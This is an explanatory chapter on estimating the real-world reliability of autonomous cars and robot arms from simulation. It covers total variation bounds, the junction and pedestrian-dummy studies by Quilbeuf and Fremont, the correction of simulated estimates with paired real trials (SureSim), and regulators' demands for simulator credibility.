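In a simulated right turn, an autonomous car stayed at least 5.85 metres from a pedestrian crossing the road. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated the case on a test track with the real car and a pedestrian dummy. In two of three runs the car stayed more than 5.7 metres away, but in the other it came within 1.94 metres, closer than the 2.5-metre limit. More simulation would not have revealed this, because it only narrows the interval around the simulator's satisfaction probability, which may differ from the real car's.

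### How far apart the two probabilities can be

Let p_sim be the probability that a simulated run meets the requirement, and p_real the same probability for the real machine. They come from two distributions over runs, P_sim and P_real. The total variation distance (TV) between these distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of runs:

TV = max over all sets A of runs of |P_sim(A) − P_real(A)|

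The runs that meet the requirement are one such set, so

|p_sim − p_real| ≤ TV

Suppose TV is 0.05. By Okamoto's bound, an estimate from 18,445 simulated runs is within 0.01 of p_sim at 95% confidence, and therefore within 0.06 of p_real. Running a hundred times as many simulations only reduces the 0.06 to 0.051.

The distributions of simulated and real runs can differ because scenarios occur with different frequencies in reality than in simulation, or because the machine behaves differently from its model in the same scenario. The total variation (TV) distance between them is at most the TV distance between the scenario distributions plus the average TV distance between the distributions of simulated and real runs within the same scenario.

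The bound is often very loose. In the earlier example of a car on dry and wet roads, raising the share of rainy scenarios from a tenth to a half changed p by only 0.02, although the two scenario distributions are 0.4 apart. The bound must cover every possible requirement, including "it is not raining", whose probability changes by 0.4.

TV is also hard to measure. If a simulator rounds every gap to whole centimetres and the real sensor doesn't, practically no real run is identical to a simulated one. TV is then about 1, even if nearly all the verdicts agree.

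If an engineer can run the same scenarios in simulation and in reality, comparing the verdicts is more practical. The difference between p_sim and p_real is at most the probability that the two verdicts on a scenario disagree. The engineer can estimate this probability from paired runs, in the same way as a success rate.

### Which crossroads, and how often

Many studies base their scenario distribution on whatever the simulator makes easy to vary. In *Statistical Model Checking Applied on Perception and Decision-making Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2018), Quilbeuf, Barbier and colleagues at Inria, Renault and other institutions wanted to validate an automated car's perception and decision-making at road junctions.

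The perception system divides the surroundings into a grid and estimates what occupies each cell and how it moves. From this it calculates the risk r of a collision one, two or three seconds ahead. Quilbeuf and colleagues turned "the risk estimate is correct" into a performance indicator, written in the bounded temporal logic that Zuliani and colleagues used:

always[0,t] ( (collision ahead ⇒ 1 − r < τ) and (no collision ahead ⇒ r < τ) )

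With τ = 0.2, r must be above 0.8 whenever a collision is coming and below 0.2 otherwise. The simulator predicts collisions by assuming that everything keeps its current speed, so "collision ahead" can become false in a single step when a driver brakes. The estimate r then has to drop from above 0.8 to below 0.2 in the same step, and a system that needs a few more readings fails the whole run. Setting τ above 0.5 removes this problem but makes the indicator worthless, since a system that always reports r = 0.5 would pass.

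The scenarios took place at a four-way crossroads in the robot simulator Gazebo, with at most one simulated vehicle on the crossing at a time. The program drew each vehicle's type, starting position and starting speed at random. Quilbeuf and colleagues don't state the ranges or the probabilities.

They also give no estimate for the perception system. Their slides call this part "work in progress" and list three obstacles: a correct grid for comparison was difficult to generate, the robot software was nondeterministic, and no available simulator had all the necessary features. *Formal Validation of Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2019) later returned to the problem of checking probabilistic predictions, using a CARLA simulation of two vehicles meeting at an intersection.

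All the 2018 estimates concern the decision-making system, which chooses the car's acceleration as it approaches a junction and meets another vehicle. Depending on the scenario, the car has priority, has to yield or has to stop. Quilbeuf and colleagues simulated these scenarios in a different program, Scaner, because the other driver had to react to the car.

| Event | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
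| Car crosses within 5 seconds | 0 |
| Car does not cross at all | 0.1 |
| Car stops before the junction | 0.25 |
| Car stops in the middle of the junction | 0.1 |
| Acceleration always stays below 0.8 m/s² | 0 |
| Acceleration always stays below 2 m/s² | 1 (paper), 0.6 (slides) |

The study does not explain the discrepancy in the last row. Quilbeuf and colleagues write that the stops in the middle of the junction need a closer look, because they could be emergency manoeuvres or failures.

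The estimates are less precise than the slides indicate. Quilbeuf and colleagues give a maximum error of 0.0137 for 800 runs at 99% confidence, but the formula on the same slide gives 0.058. An error of 0.0137 would require about 14,100 runs. Using a base-10 logarithm and leaving out the confidence level reproduces the published figure. *Validation of Perception and Decision-Making Systems for Autonomous Driving*, a 2019 sequel, provides more extensive results for the decision-making system.

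### The same car with other junctions

The study used only one scenario distribution, and a different one could change the result a lot. As a made-up example, suppose the car stops in the middle of the junction in 2% of runs when it has priority, 8% when it has to yield and 20% when it has to stop. If each kind of junction makes up a third of the scenarios, the overall probability is 10%, as in the study.

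| Share of priority, yield and stop junctions | Probability of stopping in the middle |
|---|---|
| one third each | 10% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 5.6% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 14.6% |

If 80 of 800 runs end with such a stop, the 99% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 7.5% to 13%. The probabilities for both of the other mixtures fall outside it. The interval is correct for the mixture in the simulation, but it doesn't apply to a town with different junctions.

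The stored runs can be reused for a new mixture without new simulations. As in importance sampling, each run is weighted, in this case by the new share of its junction type divided by the old share. For the second mixture, the weights are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3.

An engineer can also report a separate probability for each kind of junction and let others apply their own mixture. The result will be between 2% and 20% for any mixture. Gerwinn, Möhlmann and Sieper (2019) take a related approach to driver assistance systems in *Statistical Model Checking for Scenario-based verification of ADAS*. Their requirements depend on the environmental situation, and they gather statistical evidence for safety in the specified situations. Their example is a motorway scenario with uncertain perception and decisions.

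Splitting by junction type does not help if the simulated drivers are unrealistic. In *Statistical Model-Checking for Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation*, Barbot, Bérard and colleagues (2017) tested a car's control program in a traffic jam and modelled the other drivers' random behaviour with a stochastic Petri net, which represents events that happen in parallel. A collision probability from such a model depends on how often the modeller lets drivers brake or change lanes. To make simulations more realistic, Quilbeuf and colleagues suggested importing scenes from real traffic, which requires maps and recorded perception data. They also planned to compare their results with tests on a proving ground.

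### A hesitating pedestrian on the track

Fremont and colleagues made such a comparison. They built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from laser scans and photographs. The car was a Lincoln running the Apollo driving software, and the simulation ran the same software. In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The requirement was

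always (distance between car and pedestrian > 2.5 m)

They measured the distance from centre to centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so 2.5 metres leaves little room.

Scenic sampled the pedestrian's starting delay uniformly from 7 to 15 seconds, the distance walked before hesitating from 4 to 7 metres, and the length of the hesitation from 1 to 3 seconds. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases broke the requirement. This isn't an estimate for real streets, since the ranges describe a test rather than how pedestrians behave.

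They then chose seven cases for the track: two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but resembled failed ones, and two that had only safe cases around them. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and driving about 25 runs took another half day.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
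| Failed 2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs of cases that had failed in simulation, five were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe. Fremont and colleagues report these results as 62.5% of unsafe and 93.3% of safe "test cases", but these are percentages of runs, and there were only seven cases.

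Simulation helped find dangerous situations. If it had no predictive value and the runs were independent, there would be less than a 1% chance that at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among those eight.

The results say much less about p_real. Let a be the probability that a case is unsafe on the track if it failed in simulation, and b the same probability if it passed. The real car's failure probability over all cases is then

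0.02·a + 0.98·b

The first term can't exceed 0.02, even if every failed case is unsafe on the track. The result therefore depends almost entirely on b, and the track tests provide little information about it. The marginal cases don't represent the others, because Fremont and colleagues chose them for being close to failures. The safe cases were run five times without a violation, but by the zero-failure bound, their failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Showing that b is below 1% would take 299 track runs of randomly chosen cases without a violation, or about 12 half-days of driving after the setup.

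### Why the runs differed

On average, the real car stayed 1.5 metres farther from the pedestrian than the simulated car did. But in six of the 23 runs it came up to 3.9 metres closer, so comparing only the averages would have hidden the dangerous differences.

A large margin in simulation did not guarantee a safe real run either. The third marginal case cleared the limit by 3.35 metres in simulation, more than the first safe case's 2.95 metres, but violated it in the real run. Its similarity to failed cases was a better warning than its robustness, though a single violation is weak evidence for a general rule.

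Some of the differences came from the test equipment. The pedestrian dummy had no automatic trigger for this scenario, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. To remove the resulting timing error, Fremont and colleagues took the timings from recorded track runs and used them to simulate each run five times. For the four runs with accurate position data, they measured the Skorokhod distance, the largest deviation between two paths in either space (in metres) or time (in seconds). The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11, and from each other by 1 to 4.

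A reliable upper limit on this distance makes it possible to transfer a guarantee from simulation to reality. Roughly, if no real run deviates from its simulated counterpart by more than d metres, then a requirement met in simulation with a margin of more than d metres is also met in reality. But the largest margin in the seven cases was 3.45 metres, so deviations of 5 metres or more rule out such a guarantee for all of them. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulation was not yet accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car.

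Several things could explain the differences between the simulated and real runs. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. The simulated laser scans contained fewer points, and Apollo ran on different hardware, which changed its timing. The simulator is deterministic, so differences between repeated simulations must come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

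Recordings from inside the software suggest why the six runs were unsafe. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second before impact. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between yielding and going first. A more realistic camera image would probably not remove this last fault, because it is in the planning software.

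### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

If the paired scenarios are a random sample, one can use them to correct the simulator's average. The method estimates p_real as

(share of successes in all simulations) + (average of real result minus simulated result over the pairs)

Each result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The second term measures the simulator's average error and removes it, so the simulated success rate can be too high or too low without biasing the estimate.

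Suppose 90% of 5,000 simulated runs succeed. The engineer picks 50 scenarios at random, repeats them on the real machine and compares the results. The table shows two possible outcomes:

| | Three disagreements | Eight disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 42 | 39 |
| Only the simulation succeeds | 3 | 6 |
| Only the real machine succeeds | 0 | 2 |
| Both fail | 5 | 3 |
| Average difference | −0.06 | −0.08 |
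| **Corrected estimate** | **0.84** | **0.82** |
| Its standard error | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Standard error of the 50 real trials alone | 0.052 | 0.054 |

With three disagreements, the correction reduces the standard error by about a third. Without simulation, the engineer would need about 117 real trials to get the same precision. With eight disagreements, the corrected estimate is slightly less precise than one from the real trials alone, even though it also uses 5,000 simulations.

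The simulations improve the estimate by showing whether the 50 scenarios were typical. Suppose the 50 were easy, so that the simulation succeeded in 48 of them and the real machine in 45. The real trials alone would give an estimate of 0.90. But the 5,000 simulations show that the average scenario is harder than these 50, so the correction lowers the estimate to 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84. This only works if the scenarios that are hard in simulation are also hard for the real machine.

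The standard error can be calculated from two variances. If d is the difference between the real and the simulated result of a pair, n the number of pairs and N the number of simulations, it is approximately

√( Var(d)/n + p_sim(1 − p_sim)/N )

In the example with three disagreements, Var(d) is 0.06 − 0.06² = 0.0564. The first term under the root is then 0.0011 and the second 0.00002. Running five million simulations instead of 5,000 would reduce the standard error only from 0.0339 to 0.0336. Beyond a certain point, only more pairs or a better simulator can reduce it much further.

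The correction is worthwhile if the difference varies less than the real result does. When simulated and real results are equally variable, this requires a correlation above 0.5. An engineer can lower this threshold by multiplying all simulated results by a weight below 1. With eight disagreements, the best weight is about 0.47, which makes the standard error about 7% lower than with real trials alone. But the engineer has to estimate the weight from the same few pairs, which makes the interval less trustworthy.

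### Sixty real trials with a robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the correction on a robot arm that picks up and moves objects, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their method, SureSim, replaces the approximate standard error with an interval based on the same kind of betting argument as the confidence sequences for the walking robot. The interval is valid for any number of pairs and any score between 0 and 1.

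The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photo. They scored each trial from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). To reduce chance differences between a real trial and its simulated counterpart, they ran the robot's control program with the same random seed in both. For each real trial, they also averaged 20 simulations with slightly different starting positions.

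One of the control programs had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and now had to handle other objects. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that Badithela and colleagues had trained further on seven objects. They compared 60 pairs plus additional simulations with 60 real trials alone, always at 90% confidence:

| Control program | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
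|---|---|---|
| Tomato program | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | about −0.05 | none |

For the tomato program, the average interval width fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so reaching 0.16 with real trials alone would take about 82 objects.

The last two rows come from the same robot, simulator and control program, but the last row leaves out the fourth starting position, which was difficult both in simulation and in reality. The simulator could predict that this position would cause trouble, but not the subtler differences among the easy ones. The correlation between simulation and reality therefore depends on the distribution of scenarios as well as on the simulator. Adding a few obviously hard scenarios can raise it substantially without any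 change to the simulator.

For π₀ with four positions, SureSim's intervals stopped shrinking noticeably after about 500 additional simulations. Badithela and colleagues then drew up to 50,000 by reusing the same objects, but the intervals' width still approached the minimum set by the 60 pairs.

A separate test treated one simulator setting as reality, which provided many more "real" results for checking coverage. The coverage of a competing method, which adjusts the simulator's weight, fell as the number of simulations grew. Its intervals looked narrow at 90% confidence, but they have no guarantee for small samples.

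SureSim's guarantee assumes that the paired and the additional scenarios come from the same distribution, which was not quite true in the experiments. The additional objects came from a public collection of over 2,100 three-dimensional models, after Badithela and colleagues had removed types without a counterpart among the real objects. If the simulated robot scores 0.75 on the collection but would score 0.70 on models of the real objects, the corrected estimate is about 0.05 too high. One can check for this error by comparing the two groups' simulated scores. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large set of real objects with matching models exists yet.

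### Where the correction stops helping

Hand-picked cases can't replace the random sample. Fremont and colleagues' seven cases contained far more failures than a random draw would, so the average difference between simulation and track in those seven does not apply to all 1,294 cases. To estimate the overall average from hand-picked cases, the engineer would have to know how likely each case was to be picked and weight it accordingly.

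The correction also removes only the simulator's error, so the error in the scenario distribution remains. In the example with three disagreements, the estimate of 0.84 still applies only to the scenarios the engineer wrote down.

For very reliable machines, the pairs give little information. If all 50 pairs agree, the average difference and its standard error are both zero, the same flaw as in the Wald interval. By the zero-failure bound, the simulation alone could still succeed in up to 5.8% of scenarios. Lowering this bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 pairs, and that many real trials without a failure would show that p_real is above 0.999 without any simulation.

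### Evidence for approval authorities

Vehicle regulations accept simulation if the manufacturer shows how far it can be trusted. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a credibility assessment of the virtual tools. This assessment covers the tools' capabilities, their accuracy in reproducing reality, the soundness of their data and algorithms, the training their users need, and their suitability for the intended purpose. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, likewise requires manufacturers to show that a simulation tool is valid for the scenario being tested, including how its results correlate with physical tests.

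A high correlation between simulated and real runs is not enough to support a safety claim. The size of the differences also matters, especially when the simulated car is safe and the real one is not. If the real car always comes exactly two metres closer to pedestrians than the simulated one, the correlation is perfect, but every run that meets the distance requirement by less than two metres in simulation violates it in reality.

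Manufacturers use different tools, which makes their evidence hard to compare. Wimmer, Op den Camp and colleagues describe the same problem in studies of driving automation generally. In the French project PRISSMA, Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues work on protocols for evaluating virtual test facilities, including their sensor models, traffic simulation and physics engines. Checking these parts separately can locate an error, while comparing final verdicts can only show that one exists, and can miss errors that cancel each other. For example, laser scans with too few points might make a simulated car brake late, but overly strong brakes in the model might compensate. The simulated and real verdicts would then agree on a dry track but might differ on a wet one.
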